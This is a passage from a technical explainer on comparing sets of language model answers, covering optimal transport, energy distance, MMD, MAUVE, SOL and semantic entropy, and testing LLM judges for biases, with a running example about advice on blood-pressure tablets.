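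If the encoder fails, the evaluator can still use it to find changes of subject or added material, such as the three paragraphs on side effects. To compare the advice, it is safer to extract the recommended action first, as Tu and colleagues did with their captions. The evaluator should then compare the extracted labels directly instead of embedding them, since the embeddings of "continue" and "stop" may also be close together.

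## Comparing texts and sets of responses by optimal transport

An embedding distance compares two texts. An evaluator with 100 answers from before a change and 100 from after it has 10,000 such distances, and needs one number for the two sets. Optimal transport provides one by finding how to turn the first set into the second while moving the answers the smallest total distance.

### The transport problem

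Give each text a share of its set's total weight: $a_i$ for text $i$ in the first set and $b_j$ for text $j$ in the second. With $n$ answers in a set, each usually gets $1/n$. The *cost matrix* $C$ holds the distance $C_{ij}$ between every text in the first set and every text in the second. A *transport plan* $P$ gives the amount of weight $P_{ij}$ that moves from $i$ to $j$. The *optimal transport distance* is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

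$$T=\min_{P\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,C_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_j P_{ij}=a_i,\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=b_j$$

The constraints require each text in the first set to send out exactly its share and each text in the second to receive exactly its share. The cost and the constraints are linear in $P$, so this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) apply this programme to language model answers in *OTROPE*. They have human ratings for an old model's answers but none for a new model's, so they choose the weights $a_i$ that make the old answers resemble the new ones as closely as possible, then reuse the ratings with those weights. An evaluator measuring change should keep the weights fixed, because adjusting them removes part of the difference.

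Many papers call the result the Wasserstein distance or the earth mover's distance. The Wasserstein-2 version squares the distances and takes the square root of the total, so its values aren't comparable with those from the version that uses unsquared distances.

### Matching words or matching answers

Researchers use optimal transport to measure the distance between two texts, with their words or sentences as the points, or between two sets of answers, with each whole answer as a point. In a paper, "the Wasserstein distance between outputs" could mean either.

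Word Mover's Distance (2015) compares two texts by moving the words of one to the words of the other. *Bridging the Gap* (2016) explains that the method weights each word by its count divided by the length of the text, and measures each move by the distance between the two words' embeddings. MoverScore (2019) replaces these fixed embeddings with vectors that depend on the surrounding text, and Sentence Mover's Similarity (2019) moves whole sentences. All three methods must move the full weight of every word or sentence, whereas BERTScore can match several tokens to the same one.

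In the tablets question, answer C differs from answer A in one word of twelve ("Stop" for "Keep"), so only about 8% of the weight has to move. The harmless paraphrase B shares four words with A ("and", "your", "doctor", "next"), and at least 73% of the weight has to move. For C to be further from A than B is, "keep" would have to be about nine times as far from "stop" as the words that move between A and B are from their matches. Word Mover's Distance will therefore almost certainly rank B and C in the wrong order, as a word-overlap score does.

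The original study reported that Word Mover's Distance classified documents much better than plain word counts did. *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance* (2021) traced most of the gain to normalisation, which means dividing each count by the text's length. Word counts normalised the same way did about as well. In high-dimensional spaces, even the distances were similar to those from word counts. This would be expected if most pairs of different words are about equally far apart, since the total cost then depends mainly on how many words have to move. *Moving Other Way* (2022) reviews later variants that use cosine costs or give more weight to words with longer vectors.

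Sensitivity analyses and drift checks usually require comparing sets of responses rather than individual texts, because the evaluator has samples from two response distributions and no natural way to pair them.

### Why an average over pairs misleads

Suppose an evaluator places each answer on a line from 0 (advises continuing the tablets) to 1 (advises stopping). Before a change, four answers sit at 0, 0, 1 and 1. Afterwards all four sit at 0.5, perhaps because they now describe either choice as potentially reasonable. The mean is 0.5 both times, so comparing means shows no change. But every old answer is 0.5 away from every new one, so any transport plan moves the answers an average of 0.5, which is therefore the transport distance.

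The transport distance between the first set and an identical copy of itself is 0, because each answer can stay where it is. An evaluator might instead average the distance over all 16 pairs of one answer from each set. Eight of those pairs match a 0 with a 1, so the average is 0.5, the same as when every answer moved.

The average distance over pairs mixes the change between the sets with the variation within each set. Pairing the first run before with the first run after, and so on, doesn't help, because the order of independent runs is arbitrary and the expected value is the same. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) maps 32 models using a main distance that has this property, because it takes one answer per model to each prompt and averages the distances. Two runs of the same model would lie some way apart on that map unless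 the model always gave the same answer to each prompt.

Averaging over pairs is useful when the evaluator wants to measure variation. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) draws several answers to one prompt, computes the transport cost between the token embeddings of each pair of answers, and averages the costs. A high average means the model's answers to that prompt vary a lot.

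On a line, transport doesn't need a solver. If the possible positions are $a_1<\dots<a_K$, and $F_p(a_j)$ is the share of the first set at or below $a_j$, then, as *ChronoCulture* (2026) writes it for survey answers,

$$W_1(p,q)=\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left|F_p(a_j)-F_q(a_j)\right|\,(a_{j+1}-a_j)$$

Dividing by $a_K-a_1$ makes scales of different lengths comparable. In the example, the shares differ by 0.5 both between 0 and 0.5 and between 0.5 and 1, which gives $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.5$.

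This formula suits ordered ratings because it depends on how far the answers moved. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) uses transport for agree–disagree scales because Jensen–Shannon divergence, another common comparison of distributions, doesn't depend on the order of the options. Suppose every answer is 1 on a five-point scale, and then a fifth of them move. The transport distance is 0.2 if they move to 2 and 0.8 if they move to 5, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both cases.

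Real sets of responses can also have similar averages but different spreads. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave 11 language models the same tasks as the human participants in nine business experiments, such as deciding how much stock to order. The models often reproduced the effects found in people, but the Wasserstein distances showed clear gaps between the models' decisions and the people's. In one stock-ordering task, even strong models kept choosing the same few values, while people's choices were more spread out. For LLaMA-70B, Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 70% of the distance in four experiments to the difference in spread. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first mostly changed its average decision and had little effect on the spread.

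### Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

An average over pairs becomes a usable measure of change once the evaluator subtracts the variation within each set. The *energy distance* does this. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent answers from the first set, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the second,

$$E=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

*A Standardized Framework For Evaluating Gene Expression Generative Models* (2026) notes that, with ordinary Euclidean distance, the result is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

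*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, starts from similarities instead of distances. It needs a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that is high when two answers are close. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, where the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)$$

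Sejdinovic, Gretton and colleagues (2012), in *Hypothesis Testing Using Pairwise Distances and Associated Kernels*, proved that energy distance is MMD with a particular kernel, and showed that other kernels can detect some changes more reliably. These are the results for the line example:

| Measure | All four answers move to 0.5 | Identical copy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the means | 0 | 0 |
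| Average over all cross pairs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Transport distance | 0.5 | 0 |
| Energy distance | 0.5 | 0 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel, $\sigma=0.5$ | 0.35 | 0 |
| Energy formula with squared distances | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters because cosine distance behaves like a squared distance. If all the embeddings have length 1, and $m_X$ and $m_Y$ are the average embeddings of the two sets, putting cosine distance into the energy formula gives

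$$2\,\mathbb{E}[1-\langle X,Y\rangle]-\mathbb{E}[1-\langle X,X'\rangle]-\mathbb{E}[1-\langle Y,Y'\rangle]=\lVert m_X-m_Y\rVert^2$$

The result depends only on the average embeddings, so a change in spread that doesn't move the average scores zero. The example code in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), which compares 40 answers to a prompt with 40 answers to an altered version, uses this combination. It will detect a general shift in the answers, but it could miss a change from two opposite answers to something in between. Replacing cosine distance with Euclidean distance on the same embeddings fixes the problem without adding computation.

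The kernel also determines what kind of change MMD can find. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses MMD to check whether a company is serving the model it advertises. Some kernels can in principle detect any difference but may miss it with few samples, so the paper uses one that counts mismatched characters or tokens between answers. This kernel detects fine-tuning, watermarks and compressed weights well, but it would be poor at detecting changes in meaning, because two paraphrases have many mismatches.

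Energy distance and MMD are easier to compute than optimal transport, but transport is more useful for finding out what changed. *Laplacian U-Processes for Multiple Change-Point Detection in Dependent Text Networks* (2026) points out that an MMD score doesn't show which feature of the language changed. The transport plan shows which old answers were matched to which new ones and how much each match adds to the total distance. An evaluator can sort the matches by that amount and read the largest ones first.

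### MAUVE and Gromov–Wasserstein

MAUVE, from 2021, compares a model's texts with human-written ones. The software embeds every text, groups the embeddings from both sets into clusters, and counts the share of each set in each cluster. It then combines two kinds of error, model text that people rarely write and human text that the model rarely produces, into a score where 1 is a perfect match. MAUVE compares only the shares, not the distances between clusters, so moving answers to a neighbouring cluster can lower the score as much as moving them to a distant one.

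*Gromov–Wasserstein* distance compares the distances inside one set with the distances inside the other. If $C$ and $C'$ are the tables of internal distances,

$$\min_{P}\ \sum_{a,b,c,d}\left(C_{ab}-C'_{cd}\right)^2 P_{ac}\,P_{bd}$$

with the same constraints on $P$ as before. The formula never uses a distance between an old answer and a new one, so the two sets can come from different encoders with unrelated coordinates. As *Data-Driven Density Steering via the Gromov-Wasserstein Optimal Transport Distance* (2025) notes, rotating or reflecting one set leaves the result unchanged.

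That is a drawback for most purposes in this field. Suppose three of four answers advise continuing and one advises stopping (0, 0, 0, 1), and after fine-tuning three advise stopping and one advises continuing (1, 1, 1, 0). Each set has three answers at the same point and one at a distance of 1 from them, so the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is 0. The ordinary transport distance is 0.5, because half the answers have to move a distance of 1.

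Qiao and colleagues apply Gromov–Wasserstein to answers to many prompts at once, which also discards the information about which answer belongs to which prompt. Ordinary transport loses this information too if an evaluator pools the answers across prompts. A model that swapped its answers to two questions would then be at distance 0 from the original, because the pooled answers are the same. Computing the distance for each prompt separately and then averaging is safer.

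### Faster approximations

With 100 answers in each set, the exact programme takes a fraction of a second. It becomes slow with many thousands, and Gromov–Wasserstein becomes slow much sooner because each term involves two pairs. Qiao and colleagues had answers to 10,000 prompts, but the computation limited them to 256 of these for that distance. *Distance-Matrix Wasserstein Statistics for Scalable Gromov–Wasserstein Learning* (2026) proposes a substitute that needs less computation. It repeatedly draws a few points from each set and compares the distances within one draw to those within the other.

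*Entropic* transport adds a penalty that favours plans that spread weight over many pairs. The Sinkhorn algorithm can then find the plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. *EVOSELECT* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose training examples that match a target task, and gives the running time as roughly proportional to the number of pairs divided by the square of the allowed error.

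The penalty also changes the answer. If its strength is $\varepsilon$, the entropic plan between the set 0, 0, 1, 1 and its identical copy costs

$$\frac{e^{-1/\varepsilon}}{1+e^{-1/\varepsilon}}$$

which is almost 0 when $\varepsilon$ is small, 0.12 at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 0.27 at $\varepsilon=1$. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the cost approaches 0.5, the average over all pairs, and the original problem returns. Evaluators who use Sinkhorn software should compare each set with itself at the same $\varepsilon$ and subtract half of each result. Some packages offer this correction as the "Sinkhorn divergence".

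*Sliced* transport uses the fact that the problem is easy to solve on a line. The program picks a random direction in the embedding space, records each embedding's position along it, and sorts both sets. The optimal plan matches the lowest position with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. The program repeats this for many random directions and averages the results to get the sliced distance. This method needs only sorting, but its distances are on a different scale from those of full transport.

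### SOL: each text as a cloud of tokens

In October 2026, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, combined the two uses of transport. They represent a text by the vectors that a fixed language model computes at every token, without averaging them, so each text becomes a cloud of points. A set of texts is then a set of clouds. Solving this directly would mean running one transport problem between every pair of clouds and another between the two sets, which is too slow. SOL, short for sliced optimal transport for language, slices twice:

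1. Pick a random direction and record the position of every token along it. Sorting the positions within each text gives a curve from its lowest token to its highest.
2. Multiply each curve by a random smooth function and take the average, which leaves one number per text.
3. Sort these numbers within each set, match them in order, and average the squared differences.
4. Repeat with many random directions and functions, average the results, and take the square root. A final factor adjusts for the number of dimensions.

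With 5,000 texts in each set, 1,024 directions and 1,024 functions, steps 1 to 4 took about a second on one graphics card. Computing the token vectors took 71 seconds with GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 376 seconds with Dream. Dream is a newer model in which each token's vector depends on the text on both sides of it.

To compare SOL with MAUVE, Kornhardt and colleagues inserted a meaningless marker into real web text at increasing rates. When MAUVE used averaged token vectors, its score fell from 0.97 to 0.06 by the time the marker rate reached 10%, and it could hardly fall further even as the text got worse. SOL kept rising over the whole range. MAUVE's standard version uses only the last token's vector, which creates another problem. Cutting the last eight tokens from texts of up to 1,024 tokens reduced the gap between two models' MAUVE scores from 0.168 to 0.024. MAUVE's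 score also changed with the number of texts, and with the usual choice of clusters it had still not settled at 5,000 texts.

The researchers then compared both measures with human judgments. An earlier study had asked raters to compare texts from eight versions of GPT-2 (four model sizes, each with two sampling methods) and say which was more human-like, interesting or sensible. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure's ranking of the eight versions and the raters' ranking, using texts of 256 tokens, the longest the raters had seen. Each figure is the lowest correlation the researchers found when they moved each version's score up or down by one standard deviation.

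| Criterion | MAUVE, GPT-2 Large | SOL, GPT-2 Large | MAUVE, Dream | SOL, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.905 | 0.976 |
| Interesting | 0.643 | 0.762 | 0.690 | 0.857 |
| Sensible | 0.833 | 0.929 | 0.881 | 0.976 |

SOL agreed with the raters better than MAUVE did in 16 of 18 comparisons, tied in one and lost one, across two text lengths, three language models and three criteria. This is good evidence that SOL ranks text generators better than MAUVE does, though some of the gaps are small. With eight versions to rank, the smallest possible change in the correlation is 0.024, and SOL led by only that much on "human-like" with GPT-2 Large at 1,024 tokens (0.881 against 0.857). The raters also never saw the texts that SOL scored, because the original set was incomplete and the researchers generated new texts from the same eight versions.

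The evidence is weaker for measuring changes in meaning. Nobody asked the raters whether two sets of answers gave the same advice. SOL's designers also wanted it to respond to any change in the text. When they shuffled 1% of the words, the squared distance rose by 46% with GPT-2 Large but only by 2 to 6% with three encoders trained for similarity in meaning. They saw this as a weakness of those three encoders, but an evaluator who wants paraphrases to score as equal would prefer the less sensitive encoders.

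The choice of language model also affects which part of an answer counts most. In GPT-2 and similar models, each token's vector depends only on the text before it, so an edit near the start changes many more vectors than an edit near the end. With OLMo 2, a model of this type, shuffling some words in the first 5% of each text raised SOL from 0.87 to 2.05, while the same shuffle in the last 5% raised it only to 0.91. Reversing advice given in the last sentence might therefore barely change the score. With Dream, the two shuffles had about the same effect on SOL.

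### Positive distances when nothing has changed

Two sets of answers from the same model are rarely identical, and every difference between them adds to the transport distance. Suppose a model advises continuing half the time and stopping half the time, and an evaluator draws two sets of answers from it without changing anything. The true distance is 0, but the measured distance averages 0.27 with four answers in each set, 0.09 with 40, and 0.03 with 400.

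Real embeddings make this worse. Many answers coincide on the line, but two answers in an embedding space usually coincide only if their wording is identical. Every other answer has to move at least as far as its nearest neighbour in the other set, even when both give the same advice. SOL has such a floor too. With Dream, two separate samples of 5,000 real web texts scored 2.07, while a language model's texts scored 22.2 against real ones.

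The floor, which is the distance that sampling noise alone produces, can be a large part of the score. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) resampled the human answers and compared them with the full set, which gave a Wasserstein distance of about 0.1. Spreading guesses evenly over the scale scored only 0.2. A model that scores 0.12 is therefore close to the best that the data can show, but a reader who didn't know the floor would think it had a lot of room for improvement.

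Energy distance can be corrected simply by leaving each answer's distance to itself out of the average within a set. That distance is always 0, so including it makes the set look less varied than it is. With the correction, the energy distance between two samples from the same model and prompt averages 0 and is sometimes slightly negative. The code in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* keeps the self-distances, so with 40 answers per set, its scores for such samples average about 5% of the typical distance between two answers. Transport has no equally simple correction, so evaluators need either a *null comparison*, which measures the distance between two samples of the same size from the same model and prompt, or a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets.

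### Where the costs come from

More samples don't help if the costs are wrong. In the example of 100 answers to the tablets question, the harmless change moved 20 answers from A to B, and the dangerous one moved five from A to C. If the encoder puts paraphrases at a cosine distance of 0.14 and reversals at 0.10, the averages that Nikiema and colleagues found for synonyms and negations with all-MiniLM-L12-v2, the harmless change has a transport cost of $0.20\times0.14=0.028$ and the dangerous one $0.05\times0.10=0.005$. The harmless change is therefore measured as more than five times as large, even though the transport programme was solved correctly.

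Instead of taking the costs from an encoder, an evaluator can label each answer with the action it recommends and set the costs by hand: 0 between answers that recommend the same action, 1 between continuing and stopping, and perhaps 0.5 between either of those and no advice. The harmless change then has a transport cost of 0 and the dangerous one 0.05. The evaluator has to justify the choice of 0.5, and a person or model has to read every answer and label it correctly.

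## Asking a language model to judge the difference

An LLM judge can do the labelling needed for hand-set transport costs and can also compare answers directly. The results depend a good deal on how the evaluator asks the question.

### Five ways to ask

| Design | What the judge returns | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Same or different | A verdict on a pair | One clear criterion, such as the recommended action |
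| Graded scale | A number for a pair | Differences of degree, such as how much of the content survives |
| Odd one out | The text that differs most from two others | Differences that are hard to put on a scale |
| Separate labels | One label for each answer | Large sets, if the evaluator can list the possible labels |
| Open description | A statement of what changed | Changes that nobody thought to look for |

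A graded scale needs a description of its points, because the descriptions affect the scores. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio et al., 2026) altered one sentence in Wikipedia passages of up to 19 sentences and had seven language models score each altered passage from 0 to 100 for similarity in meaning to the original. The prompt described four bands of scores. Removing those descriptions raised Gemma 4's average score for passages with an inserted "not" from 81 to 91. Replacing them with descriptions adapted from a standard sentence-similarity task, which reward equivalence more than a shared subject, lowered the average to 64.

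A model may also use only a few of the scores on a long scale. In one set of comparisons, 78% of GPT-4o's scores were 25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76, the numbers on either side of the band boundaries. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found that models' scores agreed best with people's on the 0–5 scale.

The odd-one-out design is easy to check against experts, because they can do the same task as the judge. It also gives a baseline, since a judge shown two old answers and one new one in random order should pick the new one a third of the time if nothing has changed. But using two old answers and one new one can miss a real change. Suppose half the old answers say to stop the tablets, half say to continue, and all the new ones say to continue. The new answer is the odd one only when both old answers say "stop", which happens in a quarter of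 draws. In another quarter, all three agree and the judge has to guess. The judge therefore picks the new answer $\frac14+\frac14\cdot\frac13=\frac13$ of the time, as if nothing had changed. With two new answers and one old one, the judge picks the old one two thirds of the time, so the evaluator should run both arrangements.

For large sets, labeling each answer separately requires the least reading. With 100 answers before a change and 100 after it, the judge reads 200 answers instead of 10,000 pairs, and the evaluator compares the label counts. The labels should come from a short fixed list, because a model's own wording can vary. Aksoy and colleagues had Gemma 4 turn each document into a list of facts, and a program then counted the exact matches between two lists. Identical documents scored only 58 out of 100 on average, because the model worded the facts differently each time. For one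 sentence about a ship, it gave the subject as "the half-built sloop" on one pass and as "Stork", the ship's name, on the other.

A language model judge's labels on single answers can be imprecise. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language model judges and people rated 300 outputs for traits such as deference and guardedness. The correlation between their ratings of single outputs ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait, and agreement was much better after the researchers averaged the ratings for each model. These averages are usually enough to check for drift, but blocking individual bad answers requires a judge that is right about each one.

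Open descriptions work best as a first step, as in the comparisons by Kempf and colleagues and Pope and colleagues. Once the judge proposes a difference, the evaluator can turn it into a label and count how many fresh answers fit it.

### A prompt for the tablets question

A same-or-different prompt for the blood-pressure example could read:

> A patient asked: "My blood pressure is normal now. Should I stop my tablets?" Here are two answers.
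>
> Compare only what each answer tells the patient to do about the tablets: continue, stop, or no advice. Ignore tone, length, wording and extra information, unless the extra information changes that advice.
>
> Reply SAME if both answers give the same advice and DIFFERENT if they do not. Reply UNCLEAR if either answer contradicts itself.
>
> First answer: [text]
> Second answer: [text]

A good judge should return SAME when comparing answer A with B (the paraphrase), D (the added side effects) or F (the joke), and DIFFERENT when comparing it with C ("Stop") or E (the refusal). To label each answer separately, the evaluator shows the judge one answer at a time and asks for CONTINUE, STOP, NO ADVICE or UNCLEAR.

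The prompt avoids the word "similar" because it would leave the judge to decide how much each kind of difference counts. The prompt in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* is for rating semantic similarity, but it also lists sentence structure and vocabulary overlap as things to consider. A judge following it would give B a lower score for its wording, which is the same flaw that word-overlap scores have.

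### Entailment and semantic entropy

An older approach uses a smaller classifier trained to recognise *entailment*. One text entails another if a reader can infer the second from the first. The classifier takes two texts and returns "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral".

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, count two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, given the question. Both directions matter, because "Stop your tablets and rest" entails "Stop your tablets" but not the reverse. Their method has three steps:

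1. Sample several answers to the same prompt.
2. Compare each answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions. Add it to a group if both results are "entailment", and start a new group if no existing one fits.
3. Work out each group's share of the total, and compute the entropy of those shares.

The result is the *semantic entropy*. If group $c$ has a share $p_c$,

$$SE=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

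Kuhn and colleagues calculate each group's share by adding up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in that group. If the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy over exact wordings is 0.94, but the semantic entropy is 0.33. When those probabilities aren't available, you can estimate the shares by counting the answers in each group. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports similar performance with this method.

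Suppose that seven of ten answers to the tablets question say to continue, two say to stop, and one gives no advice. Then

$$SE=-(0.7\ln0.7+0.2\ln0.2+0.1\ln0.1)\approx0.25+0.32+0.23=0.80$$

The minimum is 0, when all ten answers are in one group, and the maximum is $\ln 10\approx2.30$, when each has its own.

Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to flag answers that are probably wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranked the wrong one as less certain about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over exact wordings. But it measures how much the answers in one set vary, not how far two sets differ. If, after fine-tuning, seven answers say to stop, two say to continue and one gives no advice, the entropy is still 0.80. To detect this change, the evaluator has to group all 20 answers together by meaning and compare each group's share before and after fine-tuning.

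The classifier does fairly well on short answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found it 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs merged by a small classifier of the same type and found 8% of the merges clearly wrong. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared groupings by a language model, a classifier and embeddings with a person's groupings, and no method was best on every measure. All three studies tested judgments of whether outputs mean the same thing, not of how good they are.

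### Long answers that agree in part

Two-way entailment overstates the difference between answers that share a main point but differ in detail. Suppose all ten answers say to continue the tablets, and each mentions a different side effect. No answer entails any other, so the method forms ten groups and the entropy is 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. By this measure, a model that always gives the same advice is nearly three times as uncertain as one that tells two patients in ten to stop.

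*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports a case in which several answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" correctly named Canberra but added invented details, and the entropy came out near its maximum. Even a small difference in precision can split a group of answers. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the method separated answers that gave the exact day of a broadcaster's launch from answers that gave only the year.

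Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured two opposite errors. Entailment classifiers gave short and long versions of the same correct answer an average similarity of only 0.29, while an ordinary sentence encoder gave 0.91 to pairs in which the researchers had changed the key fact. They then trained an encoder that reads the question along with each answer, and it improved existing uncertainty methods in 120 of 126 tests. The training assumed that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That is true for questions about capital cities, but two sound pieces of medical advice can recommend different things.

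*BALAR* (2026) uses a looser rule, which counts two answers as equivalent if neither contradicts the other and at least one entails the other. Under this rule, answer D matches A. But two long answers that list different side effects are neutral in both directions, so they don't match, even though both match A. The groups therefore depend on which answer the program processes first.

For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into claims. A language model wrote questions that each claim might answer, and the original model answered each question three more times. The researchers computed the entropy of the answers to each question. This shows whether the model would repeat its claims, but it requires new answers from the model, so it can't compare two texts using only the texts themselves.

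Telling the judge what to ignore is simpler. *VISTA* (2026) asks a language model whether the core claim of one answer covers the core claim of the other, and tells it to ignore wording and level of detail. The judge still has to decide what counts as the core claim, which leaves more room for choice than asking it to compare the recommended actions. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* first extracts a short answer from each output and then groups the short answers, much as Tu and colleagues did with their captions.

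### Testing a judge for known errors

Most research on judge errors studies judges that choose the better of two answers. An evaluator can use the same tests on a judge that decides whether two answers mean the same thing, but the error rates may differ.

The simplest test is to swap the order of the two texts. The judge should reach the same conclusion in either order, whether it is choosing the better text or deciding if the two differ in meaning. Models that judge quality often fail this test. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that 25% to 76% of verdicts were inconsistent after a swap, depending on the model. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), 64.8% of quality verdicts were consistent. *FiRE* (2026) is closer to measuring a difference in meaning because it asked which of two translations was more faithful to the original, though that is still a preference. About a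 third of its verdicts on English-to-Chinese translations changed after a swap.

*Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested entailment labels. Contradiction holds in both directions, but 49 of 495 "contradiction" verdicts changed when the sentences were swapped. This 10% failure rate is much lower than the rates for quality judgments, perhaps because the judge isn't choosing a better text, but the test covered only sentences about mathematics. The usual precaution is to run every pair in both orders, as *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) did when scoring differences between paired texts. A person can then judge the pairs with conflicting verdicts.

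Where a change appears in a text can also affect the judge's score. In a study of similarity, Aksoy and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemma 4 deducted up to 5 or 6 more points when the altered sentence was in the first half of the passage. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no such bias. Moving the same change to different places and comparing the scores tests for this bias.

The effect of response length varies between quality judges. *PRIMEAPE* reports that judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%, so most of the judges' apparent bias was a preference that people shared. On lengthened answers, *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured a length bias of +0.44 for Llama 3.3, which preferred the longer version, and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which preferred the shorter one, so no single correction would suit both. *Skewed Score* (2025) instead estimates each judge's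 length bias in the same statistical model as the comparison itself.

To test judgements of sameness, the evaluator can build pairs of outputs that differ only in length or style and count how often the judge returns DIFFERENT. For the tablets prompt, A and D are one such pair, and A and F are another. The result from Hoche and colleagues suggests that entailment classifiers would do badly on A and D.

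Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family. *PRIMEAPE* found a self-preference of 5 to 11 points in nine of twelve combinations of judge and answering model. Because a judge might be right that its own family's answers are better, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank that a model gives its own answer with the ranks that other models give the same answer. Both studies concern quality, so they don't show whether judges also treat two answers in their own family's style as more alike. An evaluator can look into this by running the same pairs through judges from several families.

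A ceiling effect occurs when nearly every pair gets a top score, so the scores can't show which pairs differ more. When two versions of a 15- to 19-sentence passage differed by one inserted "not", GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or more, while GPT-4o scored 16% that high. Neither model is clearly wrong, because the prompt asked about the whole passage and at least 14 of the sentences were identical. But an evaluator who treated GPT-5.6 Sol scores of 90 or more as meaning "the same" would miss almost every reversal. Evaluators can check for this problem by inserting the smallest change that matters and seeing whether its score differs clearly from the scores of harmless changes. Asking the model to compare only the advice keeps unchanged text from diluting the difference.

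Finally, a judge can return different verdicts on the same pair from one run to the next. Repeating a sample of ordinary pairs, including some close calls, is a better test of this than comparing a text with itself, because a judge can easily detect that two texts match word for word. Under the three prompts in which Gemma 4 gave a score directly, identical passages scored 100 more than 99% of the time. Averaging several runs reduces the variation between them but not any consistent bias. Verdicts can also vary with the wording of the instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded judge prompts in four ways that kept the evaluation task the same, and found low consistency between the verdicts.

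### Close calls and disputed answers

A judge with a high overall agreement rate can still perform poorly on hard cases. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts and each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared the average human ratings with ratings from four LLM judges and many other models. The models' ratings tracked the human ones less well when the answers were of similar quality or when the annotators disagreed.

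Part of the drop has a statistical cause. When all the answers are about equally good, random error makes up more of the variation in the ratings, which lowers the agreement between two sets of ratings. The average of 25 ratings is also a less precise target when people disagree.

Jiang and colleagues asked how good the answers were, not whether they meant the same thing. Judges of sameness may well have similar trouble with borderline pairs, such as when one answer says to continue but describes alarming side effects. An evaluator who tests a judge only on obvious paraphrases and reversals would miss this problem.

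### When a constant bias cancels

A biased judge is good enough for a before-and-after comparison only under fairly strict conditions, in which the bias affects both sides equally.

Suppose the judge labels each answer separately. Let $p$ be the true share of answers that say to stop the tablets, $s$ the chance that the judge labels such an answer STOP, and $f$ the chance that it gives that label to any other answer. The measured share is

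$$q=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

If $s$ and $f$ stay the same, the measured change is

$$q_{\text{after}}-q_{\text{before}}=(s-f)\,(p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}})$$

The false alarms cancel, but the measured change is smaller than the true one. With $s=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, a true rise from 5% to 10% appears as a rise from 9.25% to 13.5%. The direction is right and the size is close (4.25 points instead of 5), but the ratio is badly off, because the dangerous advice doubled while the measured share rose by less than half.

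The bias doesn't cancel if the change also affects the judge's errors. Suppose fine-tuning makes the answers shorter without changing the advice, and this lowers the judge's false alarm rate $f$ from 0.05 to 0.02. The true share stays at 5%, but the measured share drops from 9.25% to 6.4%, so the evaluator wrongly reports an improvement. Fine-tuning or a change of model can alter length, style and model family. The same problem arises if the provider updates the judge between the two measurements, but the evaluator can fix this by keeping the old answers and scoring them again with the new judge.

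A maximum score also prevents a judge's bias from canceling out when one score is subtracted from another. If a judge adds 10 points to every score but can't go above 100, true scores of 85 and 95 become 95 and 100, and the measured difference is 5 points instead of 10.

Scoring pairs directly with a judge doesn't provide a baseline for the judge's errors. If the judge labels 10% of paraphrases as different, the evaluator will measure a difference even when the model hasn't changed. To correct for this, the evaluator can run the same judge on pairs of outputs from the same unchanged model and subtract the rate at which it labels them different, provided its errors are equally common in both sets of pairs.

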